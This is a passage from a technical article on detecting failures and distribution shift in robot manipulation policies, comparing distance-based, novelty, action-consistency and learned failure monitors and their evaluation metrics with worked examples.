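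Luo and colleagues tested their trained classifier on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, treating each taxi run as one episode. They compared it with martingales based on nearest-neighbour distance, computed either on the raw images or on the features of a pretrained network. As day turned into night, the classifier raised an alarm after 14 runs on average, the feature distance after 37, and the image distance after 161. The feature distance missed the change in one of 100 trials, and the image distance missed it in 34. In this test, computing distance on features instead of raw images made detection both faster and more reliable.

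In a second simulation, where somebody might have knocked the camera askew, the classifier's alarm came after 22 runs on average, with no misses in 100 trials. In 300 trials without a change, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%, which is consistent with the 1% bound. In a hardware test, a small robot floating on a granite table repeatedly docked at a visual target while the team covered more and more of the target with white strips. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither distance-based martingale raised an alarm before the failure, though the test was a single sequence.

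The method is useless for the drinking glass in front of the gripper. It needs many episodes to raise an alarm, and Luo and colleagues say explicitly that they don't intend it for sudden events within an episode. It suits gradual changes such as a fading target or a dirty lens, or a fleet in which many robots each contribute an episode. (Separate martingale tests on different signals can also help to find the cause of a change.)

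How the reference data are handled affects both the speed and the guarantee. Many sequential detectors add each new observation to their reference set, which Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out fills the set with changed data after a change. For the kitchen arm, evening images would gradually become part of what counts as normal. Keeping the set fixed avoids this, but repeated comparisons with the same samples are not independent, so Kuang and Xia derive bets that correct for the dependence. Luo's guarantee likewise requires each guess to be a fair coin toss whatever the earlier results, and the safest way to meet this requirement is to compare each new episode with an old sample that hasn't been used before.

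### What happens when the data are dependent

A martingale test fed every frame may raise false alarms far more often than its 1% bound allows. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured this problem in forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic, not in robots. Their monitor tracked the errors of a program that continually corrected the forecasts. With a 5% bound, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, many of them hundreds of times.

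Real weather and traffic do change, so some of these alarms may have been correct, but two control experiments make it unlikely that all of them were. On artificial scores that were exchangeable, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the code worked. On artificial data without drift, but with the correcting program running, all 60 runs raised alarms because the program's adjustments had made its errors dependent. CUSUM-type detectors also raised alarms in all 135 real runs. A robot's camera stream has similar problems because neighbouring frames overlap and the policy's actions determine what the camera sees next.

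A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm may also be stricter than a robot in service for years needs. The alternative is to set a minimum for the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends the strict bound where a false alarm is unacceptable and the average run length where occasional ones are tolerable, but warns that the average alone isn't enough. A monitor that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 episodes, has an average run length of about 10,000. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the first false alarm, not how many follow after the monitor restarts.

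Han and Qu recommend that anyone who quotes such a guarantee also report how many alarms the deployed program raises on clean data. For the kitchen arm, the engineer could replay a week of ordinary successful rollouts in their original order, with the same smoothing, resets and threshold as on the robot, and count the alarms per rollout and per day. If the count is far above the guaranteed rate, the guarantee's assumptions have failed, and the engineer should use fewer, more widely spaced samples or recalibrate on whole rollouts.

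## Testing whether distance predicts robot failure

A monitor with a well-set threshold may raise few false alarms and still be useless for predicting failure. To test whether it predicts failure, an engineer has to run the robot in ordinary and changed conditions, record which attempts fail, and check whether the distance score rose in those attempts early enough to help.

### What a sound test needs

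Suppose the kitchen arm makes 50 attempts in the old kitchen and fails 10 of them, then makes 30 in a new kitchen and fails 27. A monitor that only recognises the new kitchen would flag all 30 attempts there. It would catch 27 of the 37 failures and falsely flag 3 of the 43 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Yet it couldn't distinguish failures from successes within either kitchen.

The test therefore needs harmless changes like the cloth as well as harmful ones like the glass. It also helps to report results separately for each condition, because this would show the weakness of the kitchen-recognising monitor, which flags either everything or nothing within each kitchen.

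Some kinds of change should be kept out of the monitor's design and saved for the final test. If an engineer picks the layer, the number of neighbours and the threshold by trying them on the cloth and the glass, the monitor is fitted to those two changes. Testing it on a dimmer lamp or a lower worktop then gives a fairer idea of how it will handle other unexpected changes. For the same reason, the rollouts used to set the threshold can't also be used for testing.

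The unit of analysis is the rollout, even though the monitor scores individual frames. Forty failed rollouts of 300 frames each contain 12,000 frames but only 40 failures. If the monitor catches 32 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 65% to 90%, so another monitor that catches 35 may not be better.

Rollout length can also reveal whether an attempt failed. If each attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, the long attempts are mostly failures, and elapsed time alone would predict failure fairly well. Seligmann and colleagues avoided this by training their policies to return to a home position after finishing and by letting every attempt run to the time limit. They also kept every altered task possible, so that standing still was never the right response.

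### Measuring how early an alarm comes

The average time of the first alarm is a poor measure by itself, since a monitor that raises an alarm on the first frame of every rollout would get the best possible score. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) found a mild case of this problem when comparing failure monitors on several robot policies. With the π₀ policy, Diff-DAgger, a score based on the policy's own training loss, raised its alarms on average 16% of the way through a failed rollout, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531 because it also flagged most of the successful rollouts.

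Averaging over only the failures that a monitor catches has the opposite flaw, because it ignores the failures the monitor misses. On OpenVLA, one classifier in the same comparison raised its alarms an average of 10% of the rollout before the failures began, but it caught only about 12 of 75 failures.

The penalised detection time in VLA-FAIL counts each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the rollout. With time scaled to run from 0 to 1, suppose a monitor raises alarms in three failed rollouts at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and misses a fourth. Its penalised detection time is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A lower threshold might catch all four failures, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and reduce the average to 0.3, but also trigger a false alarm.

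To take false alarms into account, Seligmann's group plot the detection time against precision for every useful threshold and measure the area under the curve. Say the test has four failures and six successes. Flagging everything at once gives a precision of 0.4 and a detection time of 0. The lower threshold flags four failures and one success, so its precision is 0.8, and the higher one flags only failures, so its precision is 1. The area is

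(0.8 − 0.4) × 0.3 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.22,

and lower is better. The calculation starts at a precision of 0.4, the share of failures, because anyone can reach that by flagging every rollout.

A monitor that detects nothing has a detection time of 1 throughout. Because the range of precision starts at 0.4, its area is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is the policy's success rate. A policy that usually fails therefore makes every monitor look fast. Dividing the area by the success rate corrects for this and gives the average detection time over the range of precision, here 0.22/0.6, or 0.37.

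Liu and colleagues use a balanced version of the time-weighted accuracy that Römer and colleagues introduced with FIPER. It needs a fixed threshold:

score = ½ · [average of (1 − alarm time) over failures + share of successes with no alarm],

where a missed failure contributes zero. In the example, the lower threshold scores ½ × (0.70 + 0.83) = 0.77 and the higher one ½ × (0.50 + 1) = 0.75. Never raising an alarm scores 0.5, and so does always raising one at the start.

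Even an excellent monitor may score well below 1 on this measure. If failures only become detectable 60% of the way through a rollout, a monitor that catches every failure at that moment, with no false alarms, scores ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.7. This makes scores hard to compare across policies or tasks.

An alternative is to mark when each failure begins and measure how long before or after that moment the alarm comes. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark these moments in videos of failed rollouts. Four researchers checked 76 of the videos and agreed with its marks in 91% of their ratings. Seligmann and colleagues decided against marking failure times because a policy can drop a block and try again, which makes the choice of moment rather arbitrary.

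### Distance against action consistency in VLA-FAIL

Besides its distance score, VLA-FAIL uses a check called action chunk consistency, which compares the robot's successive plans. X-VLA and π₀.₅ usually carry out only the first 10 actions of a plan before making a new one. The unused part of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one, so the monitor compares where each plan puts the gripper. It divides the difference by how far the new plan moves the gripper, because a two-centimetre difference matters more in a slow, precise motion than in a fast one. It then smooths the result heavily over time, because a single change of plan doesn't necessarily mean the robot is failing.

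The six real tasks were stacking small blocks, putting red cubes in a drawer, nesting cups, a multi-step task in a toy kitchen, stacking two T-shaped objects, and putting a named cup in a toy mixer. The team ran roughly 50 ordinary and 30 altered rollouts for most combinations of task and policy. The alterations included objects outside their usual area, new colours, extra blocks and distracting objects.

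They also used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark of altered household tasks, with about 2,400 rollouts in each of four task groups. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and the share of rollouts that failed, which is the area that guessing would achieve.

| Task | X-VLA: failures | Distance | Action consistency | π₀.₅: failures | Distance | Action consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
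| Blocks | 54% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 44% | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Drawer | 29% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 28% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Cups | 47% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 53% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| T-shapes | 79% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 66% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Average, real tasks | 53% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 43% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Average, LIBERO-Plus | 36% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 17% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

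Distance predicts failure clearly better than guessing in every row. It beats action consistency on the drawer task with both policies but does much worse on several others, especially blocks and kitchen with π₀.₅. According to the team, action consistency works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot's movements jerky, as happened on blocks and kitchen. Distance tends to do better when the robot smoothly repeats a failing action or falls back on a default motion that doesn't suit the scene, because successive plans then agree and action consistency has no inconsistency to detect.

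Distance's scores on LIBERO-Plus, 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π₀.₅, exaggerate how much better it predicts failure for X-VLA. X-VLA failed about twice as often, so guessing would also score higher for it. Comparing distance with action consistency within each policy avoids this problem, and distance scores lower than action consistency on average for both policies.

Whether distance or action consistency warned earlier depended on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the area under the detection-time curve was 0.20 for distance and 0.27 for action consistency, so distance warned earlier. With π₀.₅, the areas were 0.52 and 0.46, so action consistency warned earlier. Dividing the areas by the success rates gives average detection times of about 31% of the rollout for distance and 43% for action consistency with X-VLA, and about 62% and 55% with π₀.₅. Distance has an advantage in timing because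 it needs no smoothing, but this doesn't help if the features barely change until late in the rollout.

The full monitor raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold. In the team's averages, action consistency alone has a slightly larger precision-recall area than the combination (0.96 compared with 0.94 for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, and 0.75 compared with 0.72 for π₀.₅), although the team argues that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The clearest gain from adding distance is earlier alarms with X-VLA, where the detection-time area falls from 0.27 to 0.18. Action consistency may also have had a slight advantage, because the team tuned its settings on the cups task and on one of the four LIBERO-Plus groups.

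These areas summarize performance across all possible thresholds, and a single threshold can perform much worse. On the real tasks, the team calibrated on 20 successful rollouts with a 5% target for false alarms. By the conformal rule in the previous section, the threshold is the highest of the 20 maxima, so one unusual rollout can set it too high. With X-VLA on the blocks task, distance had a precision-recall area of 0.83 but caught only 7% of failures at this threshold. With π₀.₅ it caught 3% on blocks and 1% in the kitchen. With X-VLA it caught 96% on the drawer task and all of the failures in the kitchen, so calibration can work, but an engineer with 20 rollouts can't know in advance whether it will.

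More calibration data didn't rescue π₀.₅ in simulation. With 100 calibration rollouts per group of tasks, distance caught between 20% and 44% of its failures. (For X-VLA, the team reports that distance caught every failure in all four groups, at precisions of 0.87 to 0.98. This is hard to reconcile with precision-recall areas of 0.85 to 0.90 on the same benchmark, so it is safer to rely on the areas.)

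The real-robot results probably look more certain than they are, for two reasons. The published confidence intervals are often very narrow, but they come from scoring the same 80 rollouts with three different noise samples, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary with a different set of rollouts. The team also notes that most attempts in altered set-ups failed, whereas ordinary attempts did much better. Because the figures pool the two, a monitor could get part of its score just by detecting the alteration, like the monitor that detected the new kitchen.

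### What the 2025 monitors achieve in other hands

FIPER, FAIL-Detect and SAFE, all from 2025, are the usual baselines. Römer and colleagues reported that FIPER was the most accurate and the fastest method in their five environments. In the FAIL-Detect tests, Xu and colleagues compared several signals, including measures of how smooth and consistent the actions were, and found that logpZO, a flow-based novelty score, performed most consistently. SAFE is a classifier and, unlike the other two, learns from failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

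Liu's group tested logpZO, random network distillation and their own monitor, ReAP, on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. They trained the first two on the policy's features from successful rollouts only, and trained ReAP using labelled failures. One of ReAP's networks detects failure in the current camera images. Another predicts the image features after the planned actions and checks whether they resemble failure.

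With π₀ on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, the novelty scores did about as well as the classifier, although they were trained without any failures. Random network distillation had a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and logpZO 0.862, compared with 0.869 for the classifier, SAFE. With OpenVLA on the same tasks, logpZO fell to 0.531, close to guessing, while random network distillation reached 0.715. With Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video model, both novelty scores had a balanced accuracy below 0.6.

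ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy in all four settings. With OpenVLA, for example, it scored 0.701, compared with 0.622 for SAFE and 0.584 for random network distillation. On plain balanced accuracy, FIPER beat ReAP with OpenVLA (0.808 to 0.770) and π₀.₅ (0.815 to 0.785).

However, FIPER's alarms came very late in this comparison. With OpenVLA, they came 81% of the way through the rollout on average, counting misses as 100%, whereas FIPER's designers had reported fast detection. Waiting for both novelty and action uncertainty always causes some delay, but OpenVLA is also poorly suited to FIPER because it normally gives one fixed action for each observation. Liu and colleagues therefore had to create the spread of sampled actions artificially.

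Novelty scores also tended to flag failures only after they had started. Liu's group used a vision-language model to mark roughly when each failure began. With OpenVLA, random network distillation caught about 50 of the 75 failures, and its alarms came after the marked start by an average of 14% of the rollout, or about 74 frames in a rollout of 535. With π₀, the delay was 4%. SAFE's alarms were also late, by 5% with OpenVLA and 2% with π₀. If the marks are roughly right, these scores could often be used to stop a robot from making things worse, but they would rarely help prevent the first mistake.

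Park and colleagues also used failed rollouts to compute the distance scores. Each score is the distance to the successful examples minus the distance to the failed ones. Suppose a frame that resembles past failures lies 6 from the nearest success and 2 from the nearest failure, for a score of 4. A completely strange frame, 11 from the nearest success and 12 from the nearest failure, scores −1, even though it is much farther from the successes. The subtraction therefore makes the novelty detector more like a classifier, which may detect familiar kinds of failure better and new kinds worse.

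Hide-and-Seek, the paper's own detector, learns from the same labelled rollouts. Its training pushes the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in each successful one, so it doesn't have to treat the normal early frames of a failed rollout as failures. On OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 0.852 on the tasks that supplied its training data and 0.834 on other tasks. On a real robot with π₀.₅, it was at least 0.91 on every set of tasks, compared with 0.63 to 0.78 for the Mahalanobis distance.

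This study's results for π₀ show why balanced accuracy is useful. Nearest-neighbour distance had an accuracy of 0.841 when each rollout counted equally, but a balanced accuracy of 0.580. π₀ succeeds 84.2% of the time, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had about the same accuracy on the first measure.

### How far the rankings agree

The table lists the balanced accuracy of five scores from both comparisons. The figures from Park's group are for tasks that appear in the reference or training data.

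| Policy and tasks | Tested by | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Random network distillation | logpZO | SAFE (MLP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Park and colleagues | 0.670 | 0.758 | 0.526 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Liu and colleagues | – | – | 0.715 | 0.531 | 0.687 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | Park and colleagues | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.870 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | Liu and colleagues | – | – | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
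| π₀.₅, VLABench (simulated) | Park and colleagues | 0.637 | 0.535 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.788 |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin (simulated) | Liu and colleagues | – | – | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.668 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | Liu and colleagues | – | – | 0.585 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| π₀.₅, real cubes | Park and colleagues | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.699 | 0.992 |
| π₀.₅, real toy kitchen | Park and colleagues | 0.779 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.895 | 0.784 |

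The ranking of the distance and novelty scores is close to arbitrary. logpZO beats random network distillation in five rows and loses in four. Their order differs between the two OpenVLA rows, even though both rows use the same policy and the same ten tasks. In Park's tests, nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these scores on OpenVLA, but Mahalanobis distance beat it in the other four settings. On tasks outside the reference data, nearest-neighbour distance won three of the five comparisons. The OpenVLA result is therefore a weak reason to prefer nearest-neighbour distance whenever a policy does many tasks.

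The OpenVLA reversal probably has several causes. Park's group trained a second copy of each novelty score on failures and subtracted it from the first, while Liu's group trained only on successes. Park's group also averaged OpenVLA's features over its layers and then over short windows of time. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since the standard deviation of logpZO over Park's three random splits was 0.09.

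The main cause is easier to identify for SAFE. The original method labels every frame of a failed rollout as a failure. Liu and colleagues changed the labels, for both SAFE and ReAP, to rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at the end. With the original kind of label, they measured a balanced accuracy of 0.797 for SAFE on OpenVLA, close to Park's 0.823. The new labels lowered it to 0.687 but made the alarms come earlier, which raised the time-weighted accuracy from 0.498 to 0.622. Whether SAFE beats random network distillation on balanced accuracy in this setting thus depends on which labels it is trained on.

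How the threshold is set can matter as much as which score is used. Liu's group tried six ways of calibrating the threshold for ReAP's image-based network. On OpenVLA, the time-weighted accuracy ranged from 0.486 to 0.671, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst baseline. The best version set its thresholds by the fraction of the rollout completed, which a robot can only estimate while it is working.

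The failures also arose differently. Many failures in VLA-FAIL's tests followed deliberate changes to the scene, which distance should detect. Park's real robot failed while the policy did its usual tasks, with randomised starting positions but no outside interference. If a gripper closes a centimetre too early on a familiar cube, the features may barely change until the cube falls. It makes sense that distance would do worse on such failures, but the studies use different measures, so their results can't establish how much worse.

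The results for STAC, the score for disagreement between sampled plans, are a reason not to rely on simulation when choosing a monitor. In VLA-FAIL's tests with X-VLA, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve was at least 0.99 in every group of simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks. On the real blocks, drawer and kitchen tasks with the same type of policy, it was 0.35, 0.18 and 0.30, all below what random guessing would give.

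The most consistent finding is that labelled failures improve detection. A detector trained on failures came first in all five of Park's settings, and ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy in all four of Liu's. Both groups tested their own methods, mainly on the kinds of failure that the policies produced in training. Distance is still the natural choice before a robot has failed often enough to supply examples. Published rankings of the scores carry over poorly to other settings, so an engineer would do better to record a few dozen rollouts and try two or three simple scores than to pick the winner from a published comparison.

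### Forecasting success rates before deployment

Distance can also be used to forecast how often a policy will succeed under changed conditions without running the robot in them, as Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did in *Predictive Red Teaming*. "Red teaming" means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses.

The RoboART method starts from camera images of the first moment of ordinary rollouts. An image generator makes four edited versions of each image, following an instruction such as adding a person close to the table. A vision-language model then picks the most faithful version or discards all four. The policy converts the edited images to features, and the score is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) from these features to those of the nearest few training images.

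The threshold has an unusual purpose here. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold is set so that 65% of ordinary images fall below it and 35% above. The forecast for a new condition is then

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold.

For example, if 88 of 100 images edited to show a lower table exceed the threshold, the forecast success rate is 12%. The method requires only that the failure rate rise with the share of images above the threshold, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting individual failures. The 35% of ordinary images above the threshold don't have to come from the rollouts that fail.

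The team tested two policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects. Both generate motions by diffusion, but one uses a conventional motion planner for the larger movements. The twelve changed conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four added objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The robot made at least 20 attempts per condition with each policy, more than 500 in total.

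Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person near the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more, which would have been hard to guess.

Across the twelve conditions, forecast and actual success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for the policy with the planner and 0.19 for the plain diffusion policy. The rank correlation between forecast and actual order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of this size as roughly within the noise of 20 attempts. Noise could explain the 0.10 gap, since even a perfect forecasting method would show an average gap of up to about 0.10 with 20 attempts and 100 images per condition, but the 0.19 gap is too large to be explained by noise alone.

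The team also replaced the edited images with real ones from the robot's attempts, to test the distance without the image generator. The errors were 0.20 and 0.21. Using only about 20 images per condition makes these forecasts noisier, but that alone would explain an average error of at most about 0.13. The distance is therefore an imperfect guide to success even with real images, and the 0.10 error for the policy with the planner may be partly due to luck.

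An engineer applying the method to a new policy would also have to choose its parameters without knowing the right answers. The team used the 5 nearest of 3,000 reference images for one policy and the 10 nearest of 500 for the other. For the plain diffusion policy, whose features have far more dimensions, forecasts improved with fewer reference images or more neighbours.

The forecasts are probably most useful for deciding what to test or record next. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy with the planner had the worst forecasts: blue light, a different table height and a blue background. It then trained the policy further on the old and new data. The success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background. This is good evidence that data from hard conditions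 help, but an engineer might have achieved a similar gain by guessing three hard conditions.

The edited images have visible flaws. Changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows, and an object added to the overhead view may not match the one added to the wrist camera's view. Because the method uses only the first image of each rollout, it misses problems that begin after the arm starts moving. Like any distance computed from images, it also can't detect changes that aren't visible, such as a heavier mug.

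## What distance monitors miss and what they flag needlessly

A monitor can reliably detect changed conditions and still predict accidents poorly. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm to pick up a box, then doubled the box's size, made it 20 times heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or set it moving. Their nearest-neighbour monitor used 25 raw numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the box, rather than learned features. It distinguished time steps in changed episodes from those in ordinary episodes with an average AUROC of 0.90.

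The team then replayed every episode in which the arm dropped the box on the floor or from more than 10 cm, to find the last moment when freezing the arm would have prevented the accident. The monitor gave an alarm before that moment in 52% of the preventable accidents, and its false-alarm rate was 85%. With the heavy box, it gave an alarm in time for only 10% of them, because the 25 numbers don't include weight. With the sphere, the false-alarm rate was 97%, although the arm still completed the task in 56 of 100 episodes. The threshold probably accounts for some of the false alarms, since 1% of ordinary time steps exceeded it.

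### Harmless novelty

Distance rises when the features change, whether or not the change matters to the task. A checked tablecloth can set off the alarm even though the arm still clears the mugs. The colour shift that caused no failures for OpenVLA might also set it off.

In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of novelty interferes with failure detection. They fine-tuned π₀.₅ on ten simulated tasks and tested monitors on 300 successful and 300 failed rollouts from six of them. In one test, each monitor had training data from all six tasks. In another, it had data from three tasks and the team scored it on the other three, averaging over all 20 ways to choose them. The policy had trained on every task, so the left-out tasks were new only to the monitor. A similar experiment on a real arm used 120 rollouts of six other tasks.

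The table gives the AUROC for telling failures from successes, by whole rollout in simulation and by single frame on the real robot.

| Monitor | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, known tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO (novelty of the policy's features) | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| lopO (novelty of DINO features) | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
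| Random network distillation (novelty of the observation) | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SAFE, MLP version (learns from failures) | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In simulation, the three novelty scores fell from about 0.9 to about 0.65 on new tasks. A plain distance has the same weakness, although none of the three scores is one. Suppose successful rollouts of known tasks peak at a score of 3 and failed ones at 6. If one new task adds 10 to every score and another adds 4, a success on the first scores 13 and a failure on the second scores 10. The success now ranks as more anomalous than the failure, and a threshold of 5, which separated success from failure on known tasks, flags every rollout of both new tasks.

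The progress probe avoids this by estimating how much of the task remains. It is a linear function of the policy's internal activations, which the team fitted on successful demonstrations to predict 1 − t/T at step t of a demonstration with T steps. The monitor compares that estimate with the schedule:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If μ is 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.35 and the arm is well behind.

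Part of the probe's success may come from tracking elapsed time. At step 300 the schedule gives −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe's estimate is zero. If successful rollouts end early and failed ones run to the time limit, the highest score in a rollout partly measures its length. The timing of the alarms fits this explanation. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the simulated rollouts, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. A slow but successful attempt could also trigger an alarm.

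The real robot showed no comparable drop on new tasks. logpZO lost 0.07, random network distillation lost 0.02 and lopO gained slightly. Scoring single frames instead of whole rollouts doesn't explain the difference, since logpZO's single-frame AUROC in simulation fell even further, from 0.888 to 0.571. A likelier reason is that lopO and random network distillation were already weak on the real robot's known tasks and had little to lose. The real-robot figures are also noisy, with only ten failures per task. (The table averages the six tasks. For known tasks, the paper prints averages of 0.69 for logpZO and 0.78 for the probe, which its own per-task results don't support.)

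Extending the reference data is often the best remedy for harmless novelty. In this study, the policy had trained on demonstrations of the left-out tasks, so a deployed monitor could have used them too. For the tablecloth, the engineer can add a few successful rollouts with the cloth in place.

### Failures that look familiar

One of the real tasks was to pour coffee beans into a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that beans can spill by chance even when the arm moves normally, and that a spill fills only a small part of the image. They suggest that the policy's activations may change too little to reveal it. The progress probe had an AUROC of only 0.26 on this task.

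Their explanation is doubtful, though. logpZO, which used the same policy's activations, scored 0.74 on the spills, so the activations evidently did change. Also, a missing signal would give an AUROC near 0.5, whereas 0.26 means the probe tended to score failed frames lower than normal ones. Perhaps the arm's motion stayed on schedule after it spilled the beans. The probe's score rose to 0.84 when the team left the pouring task out of its training data, which is hard to explain except by noise or an unstable probe. Keeping image patches separate is still a sensible precaution for small spills.

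A policy can also stop in a familiar position. In one rollout by Zhu and colleagues, OpenVLA made small, ordinary-looking movements for the first 60 steps, then hardly moved from about step 68 to step 180, when it ran out of time. At step 60, their learned failure predictor estimated the risk at 42%, below its 50% threshold. A distance monitor would probably have trouble detecting such a case, because a still arm in an ordinary pose produces the same ordinary features in every frame. Checking whether successive plans agree doesn't help either, because a policy that keeps planning to stay still is consistent. A time limit for each stage of the task or a progress probe would catch the stall.

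Image features alone can miss changes in instructions. Zhu's group trained a classifier to recognise altered inputs, and with only image features it flagged 18 of 200 altered instructions (9%), hardly more than the 6% of unaltered inputs it flagged by mistake. With text features added, it flagged 170. But recognising a new instruction won't reveal that the robot is ignoring a familiar one. If the owner asks for the plates to go in the left cupboard and the arm carries them to the right one, every frame may match a demonstration of putting plates in the right cupboard.

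To catch this failure, the monitor should compare each frame only with demonstrations of the same instruction. If the robot is told "left" but its arm is at the right-hand cupboard, the frame might be at a distance of 2 from the nearest demonstration overall but 9 from the nearest "left" demonstration. This is another reason to keep separate statistics for each task.

Somebody who deliberately crafts an input to have familiar features may get it past the monitor, so distance is no proof against an attacker.

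### Familiar situations that the policy learned badly

A distance formula uses the positions of the training examples in feature space, but not the policy's performance on them. Sinha and colleagues describe a manipulator that learns ten household tasks. Training maximises its average performance, so the manipulator may get worse at sweeping the floor if that allows a larger improvement at loading the dishwasher. If it succeeds in 95% of attempts at nine of the tasks and 40% at sweeping, its average is 89.5%, but in a household where half the requests are for sweeping it succeeds only 67.5% of the time. The distance would still be small if the training data contained thousands of sweeping frames.

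This kind of failure is common. OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 ordinary episodes, and in Krumpl's tests distance was a poor guide to an image classifier's mistakes. Haider and colleagues say the causes include insufficient training, too small a model and forgetting of earlier training. They note that engineers could in principle find such weaknesses in the training environment, before the robot goes into service.

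The best way to catch failures close to the training data is to test the policy in ordinary conditions and store the features and outcomes of a few hundred attempts. If six of the ten stored attempts most similar to the current one failed, the robot is in a region where it performs badly, even if its distance from the training data is only 2. Sinha's group recommends training for consistent performance across tasks, which would address the cause of these failures.

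### Errors that build up as the robot acts

A robot's actions determine what it sees next. If the kitchen arm reaches slightly too far left, the next image comes from a position that the demonstrations cover less well, and the policy's next action may be a little worse. Sinha and colleagues stress that such shifts can occur even if nothing in the surroundings has changed. In one of their examples, a delivery drone learns to predict others' behavior from data it collected while flying slowly and cautiously. If it then relies on those predictions to fly aggressively, it creates situations that the data don't cover, and the predictions become dangerously inaccurate.

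A score computed one frame at a time tends to detect this process late. Suppose the arm's deviation starts at 1 mm and grows by 10% per frame, the policy can correct deviations under 5 mm, and the alarm threshold corresponds to 15 mm. The deviation passes 5 mm at frame 17 and triggers the alarm at frame 29. By then the arm has been beyond recovery for 12 frames, even though no frame differed much from the one before.

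Sinha and colleagues present this as an argument and don't measure the delay. Haider's experiment gives an idea of how much time a robot might need. To prevent an accident, the arm had to freeze on average 10 to 20 steps before it, depending on the change to the box. With the sphere, the nearest-neighbour alarm often came only after the box had fallen. When the box was moving, even a perfect monitor could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents by freezing the arm.

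A cumulative sum can detect a slow rise before any single frame crosses the threshold. A monitor should also take into account how serious the errors are. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone is in less danger if it fails to detect a distant bird than a nearby tree, and that a run of missed detections matters more than an isolated one. They also suggest that the robot change how it moves to avoid the problem. For example, a drone could avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

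### The proof that no detector always works

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm trained only on examples from the ordinary distribution can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for every possible pair of ordinary and unknown distributions. Detection is learnable in this sense if the detector's average error approaches the lowest error available to detectors of its type as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for all the pairs under consideration.

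Detection is not learnable if the same image can come from either distribution, because the best decision then depends on how common unknown inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. A second theorem shows that even when the two distributions have no inputs in common, detection is still not learnable for detectors of limited flexibility, provided that they can reject any given input and that at least one of them accepts infinitely many inputs.

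Suppose none of the demonstrations for a kitchen task contains a wine glass. Wine glasses might be a rare but normal part of the task that the sample missed by chance, or they might not belong to the task at all. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must classify wine glasses the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one. More demonstrations settle the question for wine glasses, but not for anything rarer.

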